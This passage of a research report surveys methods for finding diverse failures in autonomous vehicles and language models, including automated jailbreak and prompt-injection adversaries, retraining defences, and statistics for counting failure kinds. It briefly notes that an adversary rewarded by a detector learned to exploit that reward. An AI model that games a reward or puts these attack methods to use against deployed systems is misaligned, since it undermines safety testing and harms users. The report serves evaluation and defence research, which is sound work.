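Adding novelty to AST creates a conflict between novelty and likelihood that the searches for text don't have. Suppose the most common crash has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a new kind has a probability of 1 in a billion. Their log-probabilities are −9.2 and −20.7, so a novelty reward of 11.5 makes up the difference. If $\gamma$ is 10 per metre, the adversary earns that reward with a path that differs from the known ones by 1.15 metres on average. Each further tenfold drop in probability takes only 2.3 more reward to offset. So with a small $\gamma$ the search returns to the common crash, and with a large one it collects crashes that may never happen.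 The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes a similar balance, between exposing failures and keeping scenarios plausible, as the central challenge in this field.

Searching by likelihood alone can also favor a less common kind of failure. Suppose one kind of crash can happen in only one way, with a probability of 1 in a million, while another can happen in 10,000 ways, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million. AST looks for the likeliest single path, so it favors the first kind, even though the second has a total probability of 1 in 10,000 and is 100 times as common.

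### Go-Explore

Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) studied a related problem in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. Rewarding likely disturbances can keep the adversary from finding any failure. Until it causes a crash, an adversary without the distance hint learns only that ordinary disturbances are penalized less than unusual ones. A well-designed target doesn't crash under ordinary disturbances, so the reward leads the adversary away from failures.

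The search adapts Go-Explore, an algorithm that had set records on a video game where rewards are rare. The search stores partly finished attacks in *cells*, one for each combination of time step and rounded latest disturbance. Each new attempt chooses a cell, replays the disturbances that led there, and continues at random. The search favours cells that it has rarely visited or that have led to high rewards.

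Once the search finds a crash, a second phase makes the crash more likely. A neural network first trains from the last step of the attack, then from the step before it, and so on back to the start, so it never has to find a crash from scratch.

On an easy version of the pedestrian crossing, with the distance hint, all three search methods found crashes. When the pedestrian started further away and there was no hint, tree search and Go-Explore still found crashes, but reinforcement learning found none in 100 iterations. When each run also had twice as many steps, only Go-Explore found any. The second phase improved the results of every method that had found a crash, but it used batches ten times as large, so some of the gain may come from the extra simulation.

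Go-Explore therefore helps when failures are hard to reach, but it doesn't fully resolve the conflict. It explores to find a crash, then refines that crash towards a single likely path. The cells are also a crude measure of novelty, since two attacks share a cell if their latest disturbances are similar, even if the pedestrian is in a different place in each.

### Sampling failures as often as they occur

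Another answer is to stop looking for the best failure and draw from all of them. If $p(x)$ is the natural probability of a sequence of disturbances $x$, the *failure distribution* is

$$p^*(x)\propto \mathbf 1[x\text{ causes a failure}]\;p(x).$$

This is proportional sampling, as with GFlowNets. The reward is an attack's natural probability if the attack causes a failure, and zero otherwise. It needs no novelty weight. In the example above, the crash with 10,000 variants would make up 99% of the samples.

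*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) approximates this distribution with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a sample over many small steps. The model generates disturbances, and the simulator measures how close each one brings the target to failure. The program then trains the model on the disturbances that came closest, requires the next round to come closer still, and repeats until enough of the samples are real failures.

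They compared this with AST on several systems, including the controller of a simulated lunar lander and a system that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground. *Coverage* is the share of 1,000 naturally occurring failures that have a generated failure nearby:

| Target | Method | Attacks that cause a failure | Coverage |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Lunar lander | Diffusion model | 67% | 0.88 |
| Lunar lander | AST | 91% | 0.03 |
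| F-16 | Diffusion model | 69% | 0.98 |
| F-16 | AST | 41% | 0.002 |

For the lander, AST succeeded more often but covered almost none of the failures. This convergence could be measured against known failures, which is rarely possible for language models, but finding them took 2 billion random simulations, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. For the F-16, Delecki and colleagues found no separate groups among the disturbances that defeat the system, so AST probably found only a small part of one kind of failure rather than missing whole kinds.

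*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to a car at a four-way junction with varying starting positions. Wang and colleagues trained a separate model for each direction from which another vehicle might arrive. When the other vehicle came from the south, about 1 in 700,000 random simulations ended in a crash, compared with 21% of those using the diffusion model. When it came from the north, where random simulations crashed most often, the rate rose only from 0.08% to 0.5%. A comparison method that fits a simple Gaussian to the failures reached 1.3% for the north but covered 48% of the natural failures, against 90% for the diffusion model. Wang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between failure rate and coverage.

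Natural frequency isn't always the right weight when sampling failures. A kind of crash that makes up 0.1% of failures appears about once in 1,000 samples, even if it is the deadliest.

### Searching with a cheap prediction

Bayesian search suits tests that are slow or expensive. It fits a *surrogate*, a statistical model that is quick to evaluate and predicts the outcome of an untried test, along with the uncertainty of that prediction. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses a Gaussian process as the surrogate and chooses new tests in three ways: exploring where the surrogate is uncertain, refining the predicted boundary between success and failure, and sampling likely failures from the predicted failure region.

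They handle the conflict between likelihood and novelty with a schedule. When exploring, round $t$ of the search picks the test that maximises

$$\hat\sigma(x)\,p(x)^{1/(\alpha t)},$$

where $\hat\sigma(x)$ is the surrogate's uncertainty and $\alpha$ is now a constant that sets the pace. Suppose one test is 1,000 times as likely as another and $\alpha=1$. In round 1, the likelier test has a 1,000-fold advantage. By round 10 the advantage is only twofold, and by round 100 it is 7%. The search thus covers common situations first and unlikely ones later. The rule for sampling likely failures keeps the full weight on likelihood throughout, so those failures continue to get tests.

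Moss and colleagues used the method to test a neural network that detects runways in camera images, varying only the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. In 2023, the method was being used to support the certification of a cargo aircraft's learned components. Gaussian processes become slow as tests accumulate, because the computation grows with the cube of the number of tests.

Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, use neural networks as surrogates to handle larger searches. They combine a few tests of the target with many tests of a cheaper stand-in, such as a simpler simulator. Their method first selects tests that differ from earlier ones, then keeps those with a high predicted risk, and finally spreads each batch over different groups. They removed parts of it in a search for errors in detecting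 vehicles in street images:

| Version | Tests that exposed a failure | Average distance between failures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full method | 24% | 0.78 |
| Diversity only | 11% | 0.91 |
| Predicted risk only | 32% | 0.48 |

Without the diversity steps, the search found more failures but concentrated them in a smaller area. The full method found more of the most severe failures (3% of tests, compared with 1% when using predicted risk alone), although these numbers are small. Its tests come from a fixed pool of recorded scenes, so the search can't produce absurd situations, but it doesn't account for how often each scene occurs.

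Before the first failure is found, a surrogate has little data for predicting where failures will occur. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends spreading tests evenly at that stage. Failures tend to cluster, so a test far from those that passed is more likely to expose one.

Of the three answers, sampling the failure distribution deals with the conflict most directly, because the natural probabilities determine how much attention each kind of failure gets. It needs a good model of those probabilities and many simulations. A surrogate is more practical if the tests involve a real vehicle, and Go-Explore is most useful when no other method has found a failure.

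### Tests of learned drivers

The car in the early crossing experiments followed a fixed rule. Recent studies more often test learned driving policies, and much of the work goes into making sure that the policy itself causes the failures.

Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, compare the vehicle under test with a model of a careful and competent driver, a standard used in international vehicle regulation. Their adversary aims for collisions that this driver would have avoided. Against a learned planner in city traffic, 89% of the collisions it produced were avoidable in this sense, about twice the share for the best earlier method. The share was 80% when a Japanese driver model was the reference and 97% with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), and 74% of the collisions were avoidable under all three.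 When Xiao and colleagues moved the same adversary to German roundabouts without retraining it, the share avoidable by the original reference driver fell to 58%.

A search for avoidable failures can still keep finding the same kind. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) edits recorded traffic so that another vehicle creates a danger that timely braking would avoid. In its harder scenarios, the learned planner Flow Planner failed 58% of the time, compared with 9% on the unedited recordings. Diffusion Planner failed 15% of the time, compared with 2%. All failures in the harder scenarios were collisions with a braking vehicle.

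*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) widens the search by changing the starting conditions. It first trains an adversary that gets a large reward only for valid crashes, those where it left the target enough room to react. A genetic algorithm then replays the adversary's successful manoeuvres from other positions, lanes and speeds. In tests on two learned highway drivers, this found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the adversary alone. Grouping the failures by their sequence of events, such as a lane change followed by braking, reduced about 200 failures per driver to about 12 patterns. This grouping is probably a better measure of variety than trajectory distance, because it doesn't count a crash as new only because it happened further down the road.

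Restricting the adversary's movements is another way to keep attacks plausible. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) tests a ship's collision-avoidance system by steering other ships towards it. Each of these ships gets a new waypoint only after reaching its current one, and every waypoint must bring it closer to its destination. An earlier version with a single adversarial ship found only near-collisions, so the new version uses several ships.

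A search may also find a narrow set of failures because of the system being tested. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) rewarded only collisions, yet its attacks fell into six types. Attacks against the planner DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, while the same search produced a wider mix against another planner, SparseDrive. The paper concludes that the concentration of cut-ins reflects a weakness of DiffusionDrive, not a lack of diversity in the search. The comparison shows that the search can produce other attacks, but DiffusionDrive may have further weaknesses that a reward for collisions alone tends to miss.

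Running one search against several targets is useful because systems with equal failure rates can have different faults. In *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), two driving policies each failed in 51.43% of tests, but their collisions differed markedly. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues had already extended AST in 2018 to search for failures that occur in one system but not in another.

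## What wider search finds and what it is worth

Driving policies that fail equally often can crash in different ways, and an adversary's success rate doesn't measure how many different failures it finds. To judge whether exploration incentives are useful, a developer needs to know how many more kinds of real failure they uncover for the same effort, and whether retraining on those failures makes the target safer.

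### Counting kinds at equal budgets

A longer search usually finds more kinds of failure, so a fair comparison has to hold the effort fixed. Hong and colleagues had each adversary write 120,000 attacks against GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, then counted the different texts whose replies scored above 0.9 for toxicity. The curious adversary found about 50,000, while four runs of the success-only adversary found 11, 39, 69 and 8,395. But a text counts as different if it changes a single character, so the 50,000 could include many rewordings of the same idea.

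Counting strategies instead raises another problem. An adversary with more successes has more chances to show a rare strategy. *Rarefaction*, which ecologists use to compare species counts, corrects for this by computing how many kinds to expect in a smaller random sample. If an adversary has $N$ successes, of which $N_k$ belong to kind $k$, the expected number of kinds among $n$ of them is

$$\mathbb E[S_n]=\sum_k\left[1-\binom{N-N_k}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}\right].$$

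The ratio is the probability that the sample misses kind $k$. Suppose one adversary has 100 successes, with 90 of kind A, 8 of B and 2 of C, while another has 20, with 12 of A, 6 of B and 2 of C. Both have found three kinds, but a random 20 of the first adversary's successes would contain only 2.2 kinds on average, so the second adversary's successes are more varied.

Song and colleagues used this method to compare their adversary with earlier ones. Each adversary wrote ten attacks for each of 159 harmful requests. They replayed the attacks on three frontier models and labelled the successful ones using another research group's dictionary of 397 strategies, which is separate from the list of seven strategies used in training. They then shuffled each adversary's successes, counted the distinct strategies seen up to each success, and averaged the counts over 80 shuffles. For the same number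 of successes on GPT-5-mini, their adversary used 1.9 times as many strategies as SEMA, the strongest earlier adversary. The ratio was 1.6 on Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

SEMA is a useful comparison because it was trained on success alone, and Song and colleagues reused its success reward, training requests and base model. The difference between the two methods' results therefore comes close to measuring what the diversity rewards add. The comparison is imperfect because they used the released version of SEMA instead of retraining it.

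Part of the gap exists because their adversary's conversations carry more labels, with an average of 3.07 strategies against SEMA's 2.67. But that 15% difference is far too small to explain a ratio of 1.6 or more. How finely the dictionary divides strategies may matter more. When they merged its entries into 30 categories, the averages per conversation were almost equal, at 2.07 and 2.00. They don't report rarefaction curves for the merged categories, which might show a smaller advantage.

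Comparing the methods at a fixed number of successes also ignores how many attempts each one needed. On the first attempt, the adversary succeeded about twice as often as SEMA against GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, and slightly less often against Gemini 3.1 Pro. If both methods had the same number of attempts, its lead would therefore probably be larger on the first two models.

The extra strategies seem to matter, because the three models failed in different ways. GPT-5-mini failed most often when an attack used a fictional setting, while the other two failed most often when an attack drew out instructions step by step. On each model, the ten most common strategies made up only about half of the strategy uses in successful attacks. An adversary limited to a few strategies could easily rank the three models wrongly.

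### Estimating what is left

A count of kinds doesn't tell a developer how many the search has missed. But the kinds that appear only once give a clue. Suppose a search has 200 successes, and 30 of them are the only one of their kind. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next success will be of a new kind is

$$\frac{f_1}{N}=\frac{30}{200}=15\%,$$

where $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why, take any of the 200 successes and pretend that it came last. It would have been new at that point only if no other success shared its kind, which is true of 30 of them. The estimate is also the slope of the rarefaction curve at its end.

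The share of kinds still missing can differ from the 15% chance of finding something new. A common lower bound for the number of missing kinds, due to the statistician Anne Chao, is $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_2$ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If $f_2$ is 10, the bound is 45. There could be many more, since very rare kinds are unlikely to appear in 200 successes.

These estimates assume that every success is an independent draw from the same distribution, and an adaptive adversary breaks this assumption. Suppose all 30 one-off kinds turned up in the first 50 successes, after which the adversary settled on one kind of attack and wrote 150 of them. The estimate is still 15%, but the real chance that the next success will be of a new kind is close to zero.

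A novelty reward can distort the estimate even more. If the target has only four kinds of failure and the adversary moves to a new kind after each success, every kind will have appeared exactly once after four successes. The estimate is then 100%, although no new kinds are left to find. The estimate can also be too low. If the adversary follows each new kind with one near-copy, no kind appears only once, so the estimate is zero even though half of its successes are of a new kind.

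One remedy is to freeze the adversary and the target and draw fresh attacks independently, as Tava did to measure attack diversity retention. The estimate then applies to that frozen adversary. If the adversary draws only from A, the estimate soon reaches zero, which is correct because the adversary's next success will also come from A. But the target still fails in B, C and D. A low estimate is therefore a reason to stop running this adversary, and a developer who wants to know about the target should try a different one.

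### Retraining on the attacks

*PIPETTE* begins by studying whether a more successful adversary provides better attacks for retraining. It compares PISmith with RL-Hammer, the adversary of Wen and colleagues. Both write prompt injections and were trained for 250 updates on 560 tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. Against the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, the figures were 27.32% and 25.18%.

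The researchers then retrained each target on the successful attacks in two ways. Reinforcement learning rewarded the target for finishing the user's task without obeying the planted instructions. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to copy the actions that the original model took when there was no attack. The test used 40 tasks from another benchmark and three attack methods that the targets hadn't met in training. One method used prewritten attacks, and the other two searched for a working attack with up to about 250 attempts per task. The table gives the worst-case ASR, which is the highest of the three success rates, and includes *PIPETTE*'s own adversary from a later experiment:

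| Target and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | *PIPETTE*'s attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Training on PISmith's attacks produced a weaker defence than training on RL-Hammer's in three of the four settings, even though PISmith's attacks succeeded more often. But each of the 40 test tasks accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The first row compares 19 tasks with 11, while the other three rows differ by only one or two tasks. The study therefore shows that a higher success rate doesn't guarantee better training attacks, but it is weak evidence that the more successful adversary's attacks are generally worse for training.

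The rates also aren't estimates of how often these agents would fail in general. The researchers chose the 40 tasks from those on which prewritten attacks had already succeeded against the original Qwen3-4B, so that they would run the resource-intensive searches where a failure was likely.

*PIPETTE*'s own adversary, which earns a reward for strategies missing from its dictionary, did better in all four settings. In total, 15 of its 160 tests ended in failure, compared with 33 for RL-Hammer and 43 for PISmith. The settings share the same 40 tasks, so these results are weaker evidence than 160 separate tests would be.

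A target can also resist attacks by doing less of its work, so the researchers measured how many ordinary tasks it completed when it wasn't under attack. Llama-3.1 completed 40% of them before supervised training, 15% after training on RL-Hammer's attacks, and 30% after training on *PIPETTE*'s. In three of the four settings, the targets trained on *PIPETTE*'s attacks completed the most tasks, and in the fourth they were one percentage point behind, so doing less work doesn't explain their lower failure rates.

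### What the coverage reward contributed

The reward for new strategies may not explain all of this, because the adversaries differed in other ways. *PIPETTE*'s adversary worked on twelve tasks per update, while RL-Hammer and PISmith each worked on four. Over 250 updates, it made 3,000 visits to tasks, or about five per training task, while the others each made 1,000, or about two per training task. *PIPETTE*'s attacks could therefore cover more situations even without a reward for new strategies. Its adversary also succeeded on more tasks than either of the others (70.54% on Qwen3-4B) and supplied more attacks (8,299, compared with 7,132 and 4,282). Finally, it started from a model tuned on some simple attacks from the test benchmark, though the researchers left those attacks out of the test.

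No published ablation isolates the coverage reward's effect on a retrained target. *PIPETTE*'s ablation removes parts of the target's training and always uses the same set of attacks. Song and colleagues removed their diversity rewards in turn, but measured the effect on the attacks and didn't retrain a target. A direct test would run *PIPETTE*'s adversary again with the coverage weight set to zero, take the same number of successful attacks per task from both runs, and retrain the target on each set.

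The comparisons of the complete system don't settle the question either. Under the stronger of the two adaptive searches, *PIPETTE* lowered the attack success rate from 70% to 5% on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, while an earlier defence, SecOPD, lowered it to 30%. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, *PIPETTE* lowered the rate from 92.5% to 10%. These improvements are large, but the system combines the new attacks with a new training method, which makes the target check for planted instructions before acting and gives it feedback on individual tokens.

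*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a controlled test, because it kept the retraining fixed and changed the source of the attacks. Its adversary saw no examples of known attacks and had to discover its own. Retraining Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the attacks it found cut the average harm score under five unseen attack methods by 43.2%. The paper reports that an otherwise identical target, retrained on a fixed family of attacks, did not generalise to the unseen methods.

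This supports training on a wider range of attacks, as the safety tuning by Lee and colleagues did. But the adversary's reward was success multiplied by faithfulness to the original request, with nothing for novelty, so the experiment doesn't test an exploration incentive. Retraining also lowered the target's score on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10, and made attacks translated into less common languages somewhat more harmful on one of the two datasets.

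### Failures that exist only for the judge

So far, this report has counted anything the judge accepted as a success. An adversary that explores widely will also find inputs that the judge wrongly accepts, so the number of kinds of failure counted can rise without any new failures in the target.

The four-family example could include a fifth family, E, whose attacks never make the target fail, though the judge wrongly accepts 10% of them. A success-only adversary has little use for E, since A's expected reward is six times as high. A search rewarded for each new kind needs ten attempts on average to get an attack from E accepted and 20 to find D, so it will usually report the false failure first. A gate doesn't help, because it relies on the same judge.

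Hong and colleagues' two tables of LLaMA2 examples contain 14 different prompts, with replies that the classifier gave a toxicity probability between 51% and 99%. In 13 of the 14, the target politely tells the user that something in the question is impossible or makes no sense. The highest-scoring reply explains that cats can't be friends with people, and another, scored at 91%, says that dogs and cats can't live in the same house. The target had been instructed to explain when a question made no sense, and many of the adversary's questions were muddled, so the search seems to have found a reliable way to get this sort of reply.

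Some of these replies are plainly false, so the adversary did find a fault in the target, though not the toxicity that the researchers counted. The examples cover only 14 of the 196 prompts. The others may be worse, but researchers normally publish their more striking cases.

A small error rate can produce such a result when real failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. If the target fails on 30% of attacks, about 97% of the flagged replies are real failures, but if it fails on one attack in 1,000, only 8% are. The LLaMA2 experiment may have generated 40,000 attacks, like the other instruction-following experiments. If so, a classifier that wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless replies could have produced all 196 results without any real failures.

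Hong and colleagues checked their main classifier, but they used replies from Dolly, which failed far more often than LLaMA2. The classifier's scores correlated strongly with those of two other toxicity classifiers (0.95 and 0.92). This makes random noise less of a concern, but similar classifiers can share the same mistakes. The researchers also had GPT-4 label 3,000 replies from each method. If the published table of agreements is labelled correctly, GPT-4 confirmed only 53% of the replies that the classifier had flagged.

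The paper reports a precision of 71% and a recall of 94%, but these figures match the table only if they describe the harmless replies and the table's two axes are swapped. In that case, GPT-4 confirmed 87% of the flagged replies. Either way, the check provides little evidence about LLaMA2, because the paper used a different classifier for that model and real failures were probably much rarer there.

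### Checking a list of failures

The easiest check is to rescore the successes with a judge that wasn't used in training. Song and colleagues trained with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and used separate classifiers for the final success rates. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* used a language model as the judge in training and tested with detectors from garak, an open-source tool for probing language models. Its early experiments also rewarded the adversary directly with one of these detectors. The attacks became simpler and exploited the reward more often, because the detector didn't quite measure the goal.

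A second judge works best if it is a different kind of judge from the first. For agents, a program can often check what the agent did. In the tests of *PIPETTE*, an attack counted only if the benchmark's own checker found that the agent had carried out the planted task, which leaves much less room for error than a toxicity score. Text classifiers are more prone to error, and Kwon and colleagues note that they may give gibberish a toxicity score of 0.2 or 0.3, so it is useful to filter out unreadable text before any other check.

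People should then read some of the flagged replies. Markasserithodi and colleagues compared one of their judges, which rates whether a reply serves the original request, with human ratings on 100 pairs. The correlation was 0.84, and the average error was 0.17 on a 0-to-1 scale. This is decent agreement overall, but an audit of ordinary cases can miss the unusual ones that a trained adversary searches for. The audit should use attacks from the end of the search and include every kind that appeared only once, because those kinds affect the estimates most. If half of the 30 one-off successes in the earlier example were judge errors, 185 successes would remain and the Good–Turing estimate would fall from 15% to 8%.

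Reading only flagged replies can't reveal failures that the judge missed. Also reading a smaller sample of unflagged replies, drawn from as many kinds of attack as possible, would give some idea of how many failures it missed.

Replaying an attack on the target shows how often it works. Most targets generate text partly at random, so an attack that worked once may fail the next 19 times. Ten or twenty replays separate reliable failures from occasional ones, though an occasional failure can still matter if millions of people use the model. Replay doesn't catch a judge's mistakes, since the judge will probably make the same mistake on a similar reply.

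### What developers disclose

Outsiders can make few of these checks unless a developer reports how broad its search was. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes a search in which a security team altered 808 prompts from five datasets with eight attack strategies, producing about 15,000 prompts, or roughly 19 for each original. The most advanced strategy is a conversation of up to 20 turns in which one model writes the attacks and another judges whether they succeeded.

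These figures describe how much the team tried, but they don't include the number of different failures it found. The results are given as a robustness score, which is one minus the attack success rate. The search also uses a fixed list of eight strategies, so it has the same weakness as an archive with fixed categories.

OpenAI's 2026 account of GPT-Red relies on its researchers' impressions of how varied the attacks on a single target were. A developer could make reports like this much more informative, without publishing any attacks, by giving only the number of attempts, the number of confirmed successes of each kind, and the rule for deciding that two attacks are of the same kind. Readers could then draw a rarefaction curve.
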